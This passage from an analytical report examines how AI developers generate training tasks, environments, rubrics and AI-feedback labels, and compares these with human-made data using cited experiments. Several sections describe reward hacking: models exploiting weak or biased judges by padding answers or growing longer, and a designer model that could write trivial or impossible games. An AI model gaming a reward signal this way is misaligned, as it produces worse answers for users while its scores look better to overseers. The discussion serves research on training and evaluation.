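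Xiaomi's figures also allow a rough comparison of generating tasks with buying them. Each training step used 1,568 tasks, with 16 attempts at each. If the run lasted only the 30 steps charted in the report, the larger model went through about 47,000 tasks, counting repeats. Its reinforcement learning cost $2.6 million, or about $55 per task, far below Mechanize's estimate of $2,400. At $200 each, the bottom of Barber and Denain's price range, 47,000 different tasks would cost $9.4 million, more than the $3.5 million Xiaomi spent on reinforcement learning for its large and small models together. When training costs this little, buying tasks would be the larger expense, so a developer has a strong reason to generate them.

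| Model | Stated scale | What models made | What scored the work | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (2024) | Over 2.7 million synthetic coding examples | Most demonstrations | Reward model; tests for code | Prompts, preference labels, edits |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | About 939,000 demonstration prompts; 30,000 for RLVR | Many prompts and answers; preference labels | GPT-4o; checking programs | Public datasets |
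| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | About 800,000 examples for the second round of imitation | About 600,000 reasoning examples | Checking programs; reward models for general requests | Clean-up of first examples; existing problems |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | About 85,000 agent tasks; 1,827 generated environments | 64% of instructions; environments for 5% of tasks | Tests, checking programs and judging models | Existing bug reports, repairs and problems |
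| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (2026) | No count in the account of task production | Environments, tasks, tests, inspections and repairs | Tests of new and existing behaviour | Work sessions, reports of failures |
| MiMo-V2.6 (2026) | Thousands of office environments; 1,568 tasks per training step | Office software, files, tasks, rubrics and most checks | Tests, rules and judging models | Employee requests, vendor data, confirmed bugs |

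Between 2024 and 2026, models took over the labelling, then the writing of tasks, and then much of the checking. The rows use different units, so they cannot be combined into a single percentage for human work. Counting examples would also understate that work, because one employee's request may lead to many generated tasks, and one confirmed bug may have taken a programmer a week.

### Gains from imitation and from reinforcement learning

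Generated environments affect the pace of progress only if training in them improves the model. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software development jobs, reinforcement learning raised the larger MiMo-V2.6 model's score from 58.4% to 72.6% and the smaller one's from 48.7% to 65.7%. The larger model's predecessor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, had scored 19.0%, so about 39 of the 54 points gained between the two generations came before reinforcement learning began.

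That earlier gain reflects pre-training and further training on records of agents at work, as well as a short period of imitation. After reinforcement learning, Xiaomi also trained the models to match the judgements of specialised teacher models, a form of distillation. This stage made little difference on DeepSWE, where reinforcement learning already worked well. The final scores were 71.9% for the larger model and 67.9% for the smaller. Xiaomi meant the stage for fields where automatic grading is difficult, such as scientific research and the development of long games. For open-ended work without reliable rewards, it trained the teachers on synthetic demonstrations instead. Imitation is thus still used where no one has built a good grader, but models now write the demonstrations.

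The French developer Mistral attributes much of its latest model's strength to generated training environments. According to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*, the company built a system that can generate hundreds of thousands of them, covering mathematics, code and the search for security flaws. Mistral also said it used distillation much less than its competitors. It released a preview of the model on 6 October 2026, while reinforcement learning was "still in flight", as quoted in ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk*. Lautier's *Mistral Large 4* reports that after three more weeks, the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, had risen from 28% to 41%.

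The preview that scored 28% had already been through some reinforcement learning as well as imitation, so the 13-point rise measures only the last part of the training. The rise does show that Mistral had not run out of useful tasks by early October. In its blog post announcing the preview, which ITPro quoted, Mistral had written that the model showed no sign of levelling off. Mistral had a model to promote, but the later score supports this claim.

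DeepSeek makes the strongest claim about what caused its gains. It says that it trained DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with standard methods, and that the scale, diversity and verifiability of its generated data and environments account for "essentially all of the observed gains" from post-training. The finished model scored 74.2% on DeepSWE, compared with 54.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. But it also had nearly twice as many parameters in its main network, a new design and better pre-training data, so the generated tasks cannot account for all of the 20-point difference. A stronger test would be to train two copies of the same model with equal computing power, one on the generated tasks and the other on tasks written by people.

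### Purchases and counts that the reports leave unclear

Developers publish this information voluntarily and have reasons to emphasise automation, which makes a company look efficient and its progress repeatable. Purchased data is probably the largest omission. *MiMo-V2.6* mentions licensed vendors in half a sentence and gives no quantity or price. If Chinese laboratories spend roughly the $500 million a year that Forbes reported, American vendors supply more of the training material than a reader of the technical reports would guess. Agents that generate tasks may also imitate purchased examples, and the resulting tasks would then look machine-made even though they depend on purchased data.

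Some developers say what they avoided when training a model. Microsoft AI (2026) says that it trained MAI-Thinking-1 only on "clean, enterprise-grade data" and without distillation from other companies' models. The statement about distillation rules out one cheap substitute for human work, but "enterprise-grade data" could include documents written by employees, purchased tasks or the output of Microsoft's own models.

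Developers also count environments differently. DeepSeek's 1,827 generated environments contain an average of 2.4 tasks each. Mistral's hundreds of thousands seem to include individual mathematics problems, which another developer would count as tasks or plain questions. So even if Mistral's count is a hundred times DeepSeek's, Mistral may not have done a hundred times as much work or covered more skills.

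Outsiders can test a released model, but they usually cannot reconstruct the data behind it. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a study of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, recommends that developers state their data mixture, compare results with and without each new component, and say how many training runs support a result. It also suggests that developers say what they have left out when they cannot disclose it. To show who makes the training data, the most useful additions would be the number of tasks purchased, the hours people spent on the rest, and the share of generated tasks that failed inspection. Xiaomi has released some of its environments and their graders, which lets others check the quality of that sample but not how much human effort went into the full set.

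### Automation figures from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how much of their own work AI does, but these cover programming and research in general. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said Claude wrote over 80% of the code added to its main codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic used ratings by its own models to estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, compared with under 1% in February.

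An environment is mostly software, so Claude may well write much of the code for Anthropic's environments. But neither percentage is a share of data work, and writing a given share of the code doesn't necessarily save the same share of time. Suppose a task builder spends 30% of the day writing code and the rest deciding what to test, trying the task and examining failed attempts. If Claude takes over 80% of the coding and supervising it takes no time, the builder saves 24% of the day and can make about 1.3 times as many tasks. A much larger gain would require Claude to take over the checking as well, as DeepSeek's and Xiaomi's agents have begun to do.

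OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Building a batch of environments to a written specification could be such a task. However, Help Net Security, a security news site, reported that more than half of the successful agent jobs lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. People also still set OpenAI's research priorities, including which skills the next model should learn.

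## Experiments that replace human judgement with AI feedback

Models now do much of the judging in post-training, but developers' reports rarely show whether people would have done it better. Researchers can test this by training some copies of a model on human judgements and others on AI feedback, which is preference labels or scores from a model instead of a person.

People can contribute to feedback by giving the labels, writing the standard that a judge applies, or checking whether the judge is right. Early experiments used a model to give the labels and left the other two jobs to people.

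### Constitutional AI

In 2022 Anthropic trained an assistant to be harmless without using any human labels of harmfulness. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, start from a model that RLHF has made helpful but that also goes along with harmful requests. Their method has five steps:

1. The researchers give the model a prompt meant to draw out a harmful answer, such as a request for help in hacking a neighbour's wifi, and the model answers it.
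2. They instruct the model to criticise its answer and then to rewrite it. They repeat this four times, each time picking at random one of 16 written principles (the "constitution").
3. They train a fresh pre-trained model to imitate the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.
4. The new model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A feedback model reads both, together with a randomly chosen principle, and gives the probability that each is better. One principle asks what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to say.
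5. The researchers train a reward model on 182,831 of these AI comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as in RLHF.

Sixteen principles and a few worked examples replaced tens of thousands of human labels for harmfulness. People still supplied all the helpfulness labels and wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human labels for both qualities. However, the human harmfulness labels came from an earlier project whose workers had often rewarded evasive refusals, while the new evaluators were told to prefer answers that explained their objections. The model trained on human labels had therefore learned an outdated standard, so the result is weak evidence that AI labels are more accurate. The experiment does show a practical advantage of AI feedback, because Anthropic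 could change the standard by editing a few sentences, without paying people to relabel everything.

Too much training against the AI labels made the model overly harsh or led it to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to harmful prompts. Bai and colleagues noticed this by reading the answers and rewrote some principles to discourage it.

### The same answers with human and AI labels

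Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) changed only the source of the labels in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, whereas Constitutional AI changed several things at once. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) They took pairs of answers that people had already labelled and had a large model, PaLM 2 L, label them again. They trained one reward model on each set of labels, then used each reward model to train a copy of a much smaller model. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, helpful conversation and harmless conversation. Because the order of the answers tends to affect which one a model prefers, they had PaLM 2 L label each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

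Human raters then ranked the answers in about 2,000 sets, with three raters per set. The table shows how often they preferred the first model's answer in each comparison. The adjusted figures estimate the result if both answers had been equally long.

| Comparison | Summaries | Adjusted for length | Helpful conversation | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels against the starting model | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
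| Human labels against the starting model | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

AI and human labels did equally well on both tasks. But in harmless conversation, raters found 88% of answers harmless after training on AI labels, compared with 76% after training on human labels and 64% before either kind of training. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labelling cost less than a tenth as much as human labelling.

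The AI labels matched human preferences less well than human labels did, but produced equally good models. For summaries, the reward model trained on human labels predicted held-out human choices with 79.3% accuracy, and the one trained on AI labels with 74.2%. A third reward model, trained on AI labels from a simpler prompt, reached 77.9% but led to a worse final model than the one with 74.2% accuracy did. Agreement with people on a fixed set of answers is therefore an unreliable guide to how well a reward model will work in training.

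In another test, the researchers trained a model using scores from its own starting version. Raters preferred the trained model's helpful answers 66% of the time, so a model can improve somewhat by using its own judgement. The test covered only one round of training and does not show whether a second would add as much. All the tasks were also ones an ordinary reader can judge. A rater can tell whether a summary fits a Reddit post but may not notice a wrong drug dose.

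### Sharing the labels between people and models

A developer could use cheap AI labels for most comparisons and pay for human labels where they matter most. Lee and colleagues found no benefit from simply pooling the two kinds. On summaries, a model trained on both beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for a model trained on human labels alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

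More selective mixtures of human and AI feedback look more promising. In the first stage of *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a 2025 project to train reward models, people label a carefully checked core set of preference pairs, and models label further pairs using the human preferences as a guide. The current reward model's predictions help decide which examples to label next, so that people can focus on its weaknesses. In the second stage, reward models select data on a large scale with no further human work.

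Hybrid preference routing, a 2025 method by Miranda and colleagues, predicts how good a reward model each possible mixture of human and AI labels would produce, and sends comparisons to people or models accordingly. According to *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), experiments with the method covered the accuracy of reward models and the choice of the best among several finished answers, but not training with reinforcement learning. This gap is important because accuracy poorly predicted the outcome of training in the Google experiment. *Who Should We Listen to More?* also gives a reason for keeping some human labels that has little to do with difficulty. Different kinds of user want different things, and the choice of which comparisons people label affects whose preferences the training data represents.

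### Rubrics written by experts and by models

For specialised work, developers increasingly have an AI judge apply a rubric instead of asking it which answer is better. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this at Scale AI in *Rubrics as Rewards*. One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The rubric lists recommending about 150 mEq (milliequivalents, a measure of dose) as essential, and explaining why doctors begin with a partial correction as important.

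The researchers trained a small Qwen model on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with criteria written by physicians, and tested it on 1,000 others. They varied what the judge had to work with during training:

| What the judge used | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Its own rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| A rating from 1 to 10, with a reference answer for comparison | 31.7% |
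| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The model-written rubrics did at least as well as the human ones when the model was given a good reference answer. Expert knowledge still helped, but an expert could supply it by writing that answer and leave the rubric to a model. Even without reference answers, rubrics from GPT-4o, a stronger model, led to a score of 34.2% in a related test. Gunjal and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores, so differences of about a point may be noise. GPT-4o-mini also graded both the training and the test answers, so consistent mistakes in its grading could go undetected.

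In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a much larger advantage for human rubrics. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers and measured how often seven models from several developers chose the answer that people preferred. The models scored 39–57% without a rubric, 47–60% with rubrics they wrote themselves, and 73–85% with human rubrics. Some scores fall below the 50% expected from guessing because the researchers deliberately included pairs in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident.

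One prompt reads "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", with no interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so it rewards an answer that assumes 3% and penalises one that asks. Model-written rubrics recovered at most 54% of the human criteria across the automatic methods Zhang and colleagues examined. More compute did not help, as GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with 4 sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32.

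The two experiments are compatible, because a rubric with gaps probably still ranks a good answer above a poor one on most health questions, while *RubricBench* consists of cases in which the obvious criteria mislead. A developer that lets models write all its rubrics may therefore see good average results and still train its own model to guess when it should ask. In *RubricBench*, Gemini 3 Pro had the smallest gap between its own rubrics and human ones, at 22 points. That gap may have narrowed since, because the strongest judges tested, including Gemini 3 Pro, are well behind the best models of late 2026.

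Methods for generating rubrics are also improving. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) has a model draft several rubrics, choose the one that best separates good answers from bad, and revise it after seeing which criteria sample answers pass. The resulting scores were 9% closer to those from expert rubrics than the best competing automatic method's scores were. A model trained on its rubrics also performed 4.5% better on HealthBench than one trained on a rival method's rubrics. The researchers work at the data vendor Handshake, so they have no obvious interest in exaggerating how replaceable experts are.

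When experts do write the criteria, a developer can reuse their work cheaply. *Autorubric* (2026) describes an experiment that trained a small model on about 320 prompts, each with an average of 7.4 expert-curated criteria. A model judge graded roughly 12,800 attempts, or 95,000 criteria, for about $12. The trained model's score on held-out prompts rose modestly, from 0.756 to 0.795. Its average training score began to fall after the third pass through the data, so it seems to have had little more to learn from the same few hundred rubrics.

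### How a judge's errors become the target of training

A judge can agree with people most of the time and still ruin the model it trains. In the following invented example, people rate answers of different lengths to the same question:

| Length in words | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 700 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's rating out of 10 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 2 |

Before training, the model writes answers of five lengths, from 100 to 500 words. People prefer the longer answer in nine of the ten possible pairs, so a judge that always chooses the longer answer agrees with them 90% of the time. But among answers of 400 words or more, this judge picks the worse one every time. Because it always rewards length, training keeps making the answers longer. By the time the model writes 1,000 words, people's rating has dropped to 2, from an average of 6.4 before training.

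A judge that makes random mistakes on one pair in ten also has 90% agreement, but it does far less harm. Its mistakes favour short answers as often as long ones, so the 400-word answer still wins most of its comparisons. The agreement rate doesn't distinguish the two judges because it counts errors without showing whether they favour the same kind of answer.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, observed both problems in real training runs. They trained a small Qwen model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models not used in training then checked the results. The strong judge agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria and the weak one on 76–83%.

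With the weak judge, the training score kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. In medicine, among the criteria that the judge newly marked as met, the share that all three panel members rejected grew from 39% to 65% during training. The weak judge's typical errors were accepting answers that met only half of a two-part requirement and giving credit for claims that the answer only implied. Between steps 200 and 450, the model lost a quarter of its gain on HealthBench. With the strong judge, the rejected share in medicine stayed between 15% and 21%, and the HealthBench score kept improving.

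The strong judge did not protect against a poor rubric. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained medical model to the original on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models judged overall quality without the rubrics, they preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07 points, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 9% penalised errors or unwanted material, so the model had learned to put more of everything into its answers.

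These rubrics came from a model-generated collection. HealthBench's physicians put a larger share of the weight, 22.5%, on errors and unwanted material. It is hard for anyone to list in advance all the ways an answer could go wrong. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, removing the model-written criteria about pitfalls made no difference to the final score, which suggests that those criteria caught few mistakes.

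Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and their panel consists of models, which may share blind spots with the judges. On individual criteria, though, the panel agreed with human medical and scientific graders about as well as such graders agree with each other. The reversal between the two ways of judging makes gains hard to interpret when only a model has measured them. In *RubricArmor* (2026), for example, training on model-written rubrics improved three models, as judged by GPT-4.1. The gains held after corrections for length and formatting, but people did not confirm them.

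### How often model judges agree with experts

An AI judge's rate of agreement with experts should be compared with the rate at which experts agree with each other, since no judge can match two experts who contradict each other. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) gathered 13 studies in which models and experts agreed between 66% and 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. The rate depends heavily on which expert opinions count as a match. One judge agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%.

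Model judges can be better substitutes for experts than ordinary people are. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) compared ratings of emotional support on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two models scored 0.63 to 0.72 against the average of two clinically trained experts, while the average of lay raters scored 0.41 to 0.53. The experts' agreement with each other ranged from 0.40 to 0.80, depending on the quality they rated. Averaging removes some of each expert's quirks, so a model can agree with the average more than the experts agree with each other without being a better judge than they are. A developer without access to clinicians might get ratings closer to theirs from a good model than from untrained workers.

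Results for research quality are mixed. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared reports that AI systems had written about their own research. GPT-5.5 agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other only 58% of the time. But there were just ten pairs of reports, and verdicts on which experts disagree this much are a poor test of any judge. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which assessed how well AI systems plan experiments, the correlation between two experts was 0.73, while the AI judge's correlations with them were 0.41 and 0.54. This suggests that the experts recognised something in the plans that the AI judge did not, although with 60 examples the margins of error overlap.

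The evidence is weakest in law. For *AppellateGen* (2026), four legal experts checked a model judge on 50 appeal cases, and its correlation with them ranged from 0.45 on consistency with the facts to 0.77 on the verdict. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) found at best fair agreement between several older open models and one expert in human rights law, and the models often contradicted one another on the same document. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), however, four stronger models ranked AI systems almost identically on magistrate-level legal tasks. This shows that the four models are consistent with one another, but they could share the same bias.

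This is why checking a judge is the hardest human job to hand over. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI dental hygiene coach, used models to weed out unreliable judges but concluded that only a comparison with an expert could show whether any of the remaining judges were correct. Mahmoud and colleagues, however, found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They measured how much the model's answers still depended on seeing the rubric, and this measure stopped improving around when the panel's scores peaked. Developers can use it to decide when to stop training against a weak judge, but it relies on the same rubric, so it can't show what the rubric leaves out.

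Small differences also matter if they all go in the same direction. For *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to act safely, people revised the rubrics for 200 training examples. Scores from GPT-5.1's own rubrics differed from scores from the revised rubrics by about 0.11 on average, no more than they varied between GPT-5.1's attempts. But the human versions were generally stricter, and training agents for safety with consistently lenient rubrics would reinforce that error.

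Checking an AI judge takes much less expert time than labelling, though more than most of these studies spent. If a judge's true agreement rate is 83%, a sample of 50 cases measures it to within about 10 percentage points. Measuring it to within 2 points takes about 1,350 cases, or about 225 hours of expert time at ten minutes each. A developer would have to repeat the check in every field, and again whenever training changes the answers, as the length example shows. This is a small amount of work for a field as large as medicine or law, but it could be a constraint in the smallest specialities, or if each round of AI improvement took days instead of months.

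## Experiments with training environments built by AI

An AI judge can score a finished answer, but a model can practise office work or programming only after the software, data and tasks have been built. AI agents already do much of this building at DeepSeek and Xiaomi, though neither company's report shows how much the generated environments alone improved its models. In 2026, several research groups came closer to measuring this by having AI systems build environments, training small open models in them, and testing the models on benchmarks not used in training.

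### Building an environment from a website's name

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, had GPT-5 build 1,000 environments, starting from the names of 100 popular websites. Their pipeline, Agent World Model, has six steps, shown here with an invented online shop:

1. GPT-5 uses the names as a starting point to describe many more applications. A model keeps those in which users create, change and delete records, as they do in a shop. The pipeline then removes near-duplicates and limits the most common categories.
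2. For each application, GPT-5 writes ten tasks, such as "Cancel my unshipped lamp order and refund my gift card."
3. It designs a database with the tables these tasks need and fills it with records that make every task possible. The shop must contain an unshipped lamp order that someone paid for with a gift card.
4. It lists the tools a user of the database would need, such as one that finds an order and one that cancels it, and then writes the code for them. The average environment has 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code.
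5. It writes a program that compares the database before and after an attempt. A judging model reads the comparison and the record of the attempt, then gives 1 for a completed task, 0.1 for a partly completed one and 0 for a failure.
6. The pipeline runs the database and the code. If something crashes, GPT-5 receives the error message and tries again, up to five times. About 87% of the components worked the first time.

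The process cost about $57 per 100 environments, or less than 10 cents per task. The cheapest tasks in Barber and Denain's interviews cost $200 each.

The double grading in step 5 made a large difference. Wang and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters three times, changing only the grader. On a test of tool use, the model scored 51.9% after training with the judging model alone, 55.7% with the program alone, and 64.5% when the judging model could read the program's findings.

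These steps show that the software runs, but not that a model can solve every task. The models that Wang and colleagues trained left 24–28% of the tasks unsolved throughout training. Some of these tasks were probably too hard, and others were probably broken, since AI reviewers estimated that bugs prevented 12–14% of the tasks in a sample from being solved.

### Results for small models

Wang and colleagues trained three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models on 526 of the environments. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company, the 8B model's success rate rose from 26.4% to 33.5%, and the 14B model's from 36.7% to 39.0%. On MCP-Universe, which uses real online tools, the 8B model improved from 6.7% to 11.2%.

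The largest gain came on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests whether a model calls software functions correctly. The 8B model's score rose from 53.8% to 65.9%, but much of this gain may come from how the researchers ran the test. They made models reach every function through two general commands, one that lists the functions and one that calls them, and the untrained model may have handled this format badly. In *Agent-World*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the same two models on a later version of BFCL with their own setup and found no gain. The score was 40.4% before the training and 40.0% after.

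*EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 and other models to build 191 environments at about $1 each. Testing accounted for three quarters of the cost. One agent used each environment's tools 100 times, sometimes making deliberate mistakes such as trying to delete a file that did not exist, while another inspected the code and the results. The pipeline discarded environments that behaved correctly less than 85% of the time.

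Qwen3-8B first trained by imitating a stronger Qwen model in 140 of these environments, then by reinforcement learning in the other 51. Its score on BFCL's multi-turn tasks rose from 28.9% to 37.0% after imitation and to 41.9% after reinforcement learning. In a separate run, reinforcement learning alone raised the score from 28.9% to 37.6%, so the environments were useful for training even without a stronger model to imitate.

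Dong and colleagues' own system, Agent-World, has 1,978 environments. Its agents filled the databases with real data from the web instead of inventing records. One of its methods for writing tasks runs a chain of tool calls, records the result, and then writes a question to which that result is the answer. The system keeps a task only if at least two of an agent's five attempts succeed or agree on an answer. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 40.4% to 51.4% on BFCL, and from 2.4% to 8.9% on MCP-Mark, a harder test of work with real software. Before reinforcement learning, the model was trained to imitate 40,000 records of ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 at work, so these gains include whatever it learned from them.

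Results also vary greatly with who runs the test. Wang and colleagues found that training in EnvScaler's environments lowered Qwen3-8B's BFCL score from 53.8% to 36.8%, whereas Dong and colleagues found that it raised the score from 40.4% to 47.6%. The two groups used different versions of BFCL, and each concluded that its own environments were better. A gain that only the environments' builders have measured is therefore weak evidence, especially if it depends on one benchmark.

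### What more environments add

All three groups also varied the number of environments. Training on ten of Wang and colleagues' environments left a 4B model much worse than it was without training, probably because it learned the peculiarities of those ten. Training on 100 produced a substantial gain, and training on 526 produced a further one. For EnvScaler, most of the improvement came with the first 20 environments. For Agent-World, the average score on four tests rose from 18.4% with no environments to 38.5% with all 1,978, but the rise slowed after 500. Half of the total rise came from one web search test, on which the score went from 7% to 47%.

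It is hard to tell from these curves whether the gains come from greater quantity or broader coverage. In EnvScaler's experiment, for example, the runs with fewer environments also had fewer training examples. The gains may slow because each pipeline soon starts producing environments that teach the same skills. If so, adding a hundred more booking sites with new names and records would help less than adding one environment that requires an unfamiliar kind of work.

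### Choosing how hard to make a task

None of the building steps in Agent World Model adjusts a task to the model that will train on it. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Envs-FORGE*, start from 100 existing tasks at a computer's command line and measure the model's pass rate on each. For every task they consider six changes: making it harder, easier or merely different, in each case either within the same skills or by moving to a neighbouring one. They assume that a harder version within the same skills lowers the pass rate by 25 percentage points and that an easier one raises it by 25. Each change then receives a score that is highest when the predicted pass rate is 50%:

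score = e^(−(predicted pass rate − 0.5)² / 0.08)

Suppose the model solves a task 90% of the time. A harder version has a predicted pass rate of 65% and scores 0.75. A different version of equal difficulty stays at 90% and scores only 0.14, so the method chooses the harder version. For a task with a pass rate of 10%, it chooses an easier version. A model then rewrites the instruction, files, reference solution and tests together, and the new task enters the training set only if the reference solution passes the tests. The predicted shift of 25 points is a rule of thumb, and a real rewrite may change the pass rate by more or less.

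Wu and colleagues compared Envs-FORGE with three simpler ways of generating tasks that ignore the pass rate, using 100 environments for each. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a Qwen 3.5 model with 35B parameters scored 23.0% before training, 27.3% with the best of the three simpler methods, and 29.4% with Envs-FORGE. On SWE-bench Verified, the corresponding scores were 73.4%, 75.8% and 77.1%. Simpler methods thus achieved about two thirds of each gain without matching difficulty. The remaining differences of one or two points could be noise, because Wu and colleagues give no margins of error.

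Agent-World repeats the matching as the model improves. After each round of training, an agent studies the model's failures on new tasks and generates more tasks of the kinds the model failed. One extra round raised the 14B model's score on MCP-Mark's database tasks from 29.5% to 36.3%, and a second raised it only to 38.1%.

### A model that writes its own environments

In these experiments, a separate system built the environments, and it was often much stronger than the model in training. Self-play does without the separate system. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a single model both sets problems and solves them, starting from minimal seed examples. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends self-play from single problems to whole environments. The model writes a game as a Python program, plays it, and learns from both writing and playing.

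The designer role needs its own reward. If the model were rewarded for failing at a game, it could write impossible games, and if it were rewarded for winning, it could write trivial ones. SPADE therefore has the model write a hint for each game and play the game with and without it. In one example, about adjusting audio settings, the average score was 0.30 without the hint and 0.65 with it. The difference, 0.35, counts towards the designer's reward, because the score with the hint shows that success is possible and the score without it shows that the model still has something to learn. A larger part of the reward favours games that the model wins 40–60% of the time.

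In a full run of 400 training steps, the model replaces its set of 24 games every four steps, producing about 2,400 games in total. Late in the largest run, it won between 20% and 80% of the time on about a third of its new games. Most of the others were too easy or too hard to teach it much, even though it had practiced designing games for a long time.

Human writing made the games much more varied. Before each round, SPADE gives the designer fresh passages from a collection of 15,000 documents, such as textbooks and physics forums. Liu and colleagues estimated the share of games that were effectively different from one another. It was 0.68 with the documents and 0.04 without them, so 100 games written without the documents contained about as much variety as four distinct ones.

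### What the pipelines inherited from people

| System | Main human starting material | Environments used | Model trained | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent World Model | 100 website names | 526 | Qwen3-8B | τ²-bench | 26.4% | 33.5% |
| EnvScaler | Two existing task collections | 191 | Qwen3-8B | BFCL, multi-turn | 28.9% | 41.9% |
| Agent-World | Tool specifications, product documents, web data | 1,978 | Qwen3-8B | BFCL V4 | 40.4% | 51.4% |
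| Envs-FORGE | 100 existing tasks | 100 | Qwen 3.5 35B | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 23.0% | 29.4% |
| SPADE | 15,000 documents | About 2,400 | Qwen3-30B | Average of eight reasoning tests | 50.2 | 58.3 |

The starting material was easy to obtain because people had already produced it for other purposes. Software pipelines depend even more on such material. TerminalTraj, one of the related systems Wu and colleagues mention, turns existing code repositories into tasks, so it starts with working programs that people have already written. Another, CLI-Gym, breaks a working computer system, so the task builder has a known correct state to restore.

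Agent World Model needed the least new human material, but GPT-5 could describe a plausible shop or booking system only because it had learned from a great deal of human writing and code. The Qwen model that designs SPADE's games depends on the same kind of training. These experiments therefore show that developers can generate environments without commissioning new work for each one, but not that a model could do so for a profession whose working methods no one has written down.

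People also decided what the environments should resemble. For SPADE's experiments with office-style tools, Liu and colleagues instructed the model to write tasks of the same general type as those in the benchmarks, without showing it any of the benchmark tasks. The 30B model gained 13.9 points on the benchmark closest in structure to the generated environments, and 5.7 and 3.6 points on the other two.

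### Machine-built and human-built environments compared

For comparison, Liu and colleagues also trained the same models on RLVE, a set of 400 hand-engineered environments. They also had each model generate a set of environments in advance, then trained it on that fixed set. All runs lasted 400 training steps. The table gives average scores on eight tests of mathematics, science, programming and puzzles.

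| Training environments | 4B model | 8B model | 30B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9 | 49.8 | 50.2 |
| Fixed set, machine-built | 39.9 | 51.0 | 51.4 |
| RLVE, human-built | 42.5 | 53.8 | 53.0 |
| SPADE, machine-built and adapting | 44.1 | 55.5 | 58.3 |

The human-built environments beat the fixed machine-built set at every size, and SPADE beat both. SPADE's ability to keep making suitable games seems to have helped more than the care people put into each of the 400 human-built ones.

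SPADE's lead may have other explanations, however. SPADE used far more environments than RLVE, and extra computing to write the games and play them with hints. About four fifths of the 30B model's gain from SPADE training came from the four puzzle tests, which most resemble the games it trained on. RLVE also made the 30B model worse at competition mathematics, which widened SPADE's lead. But the 4B and 8B models did better at mathematics with RLVE than with SPADE.

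None of the five studies compares equal numbers of machine-built and human-built environments, or sets that cost the same. An experiment comparing equal numbers would train one copy of a model on 400 machine-built environments and another on 400 human-built ones, with the same computing power and covering the same fields. An outside group would then test both copies. A second version would give each kind of environment the same budget instead.

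The more it costs to train on a task, the smaller the advantage a human-built task needs to justify its price. If training on a task costs $2,400, as Mechanize estimates, a $200 human-built task is the better buy if the model learns about 8% more from it than from a nearly free generated one. If training costs about $55 per task, as in Xiaomi's training run, the model would have to learn 4.6 times as much from the human-built task.

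### From small models to the frontier

The strongest models already have many of the skills that these experiments taught. Wang and colleagues divided BFCL tasks by the number of function calls required and found that their 8B model had gained 26.7 points on the simplest tasks and 1.1 on the hardest. Frontier developers care mainly about the harder tasks. On τ²-bench the gain fell less steeply, from 9.3 points on the simplest tasks to 4.5 on the hardest.

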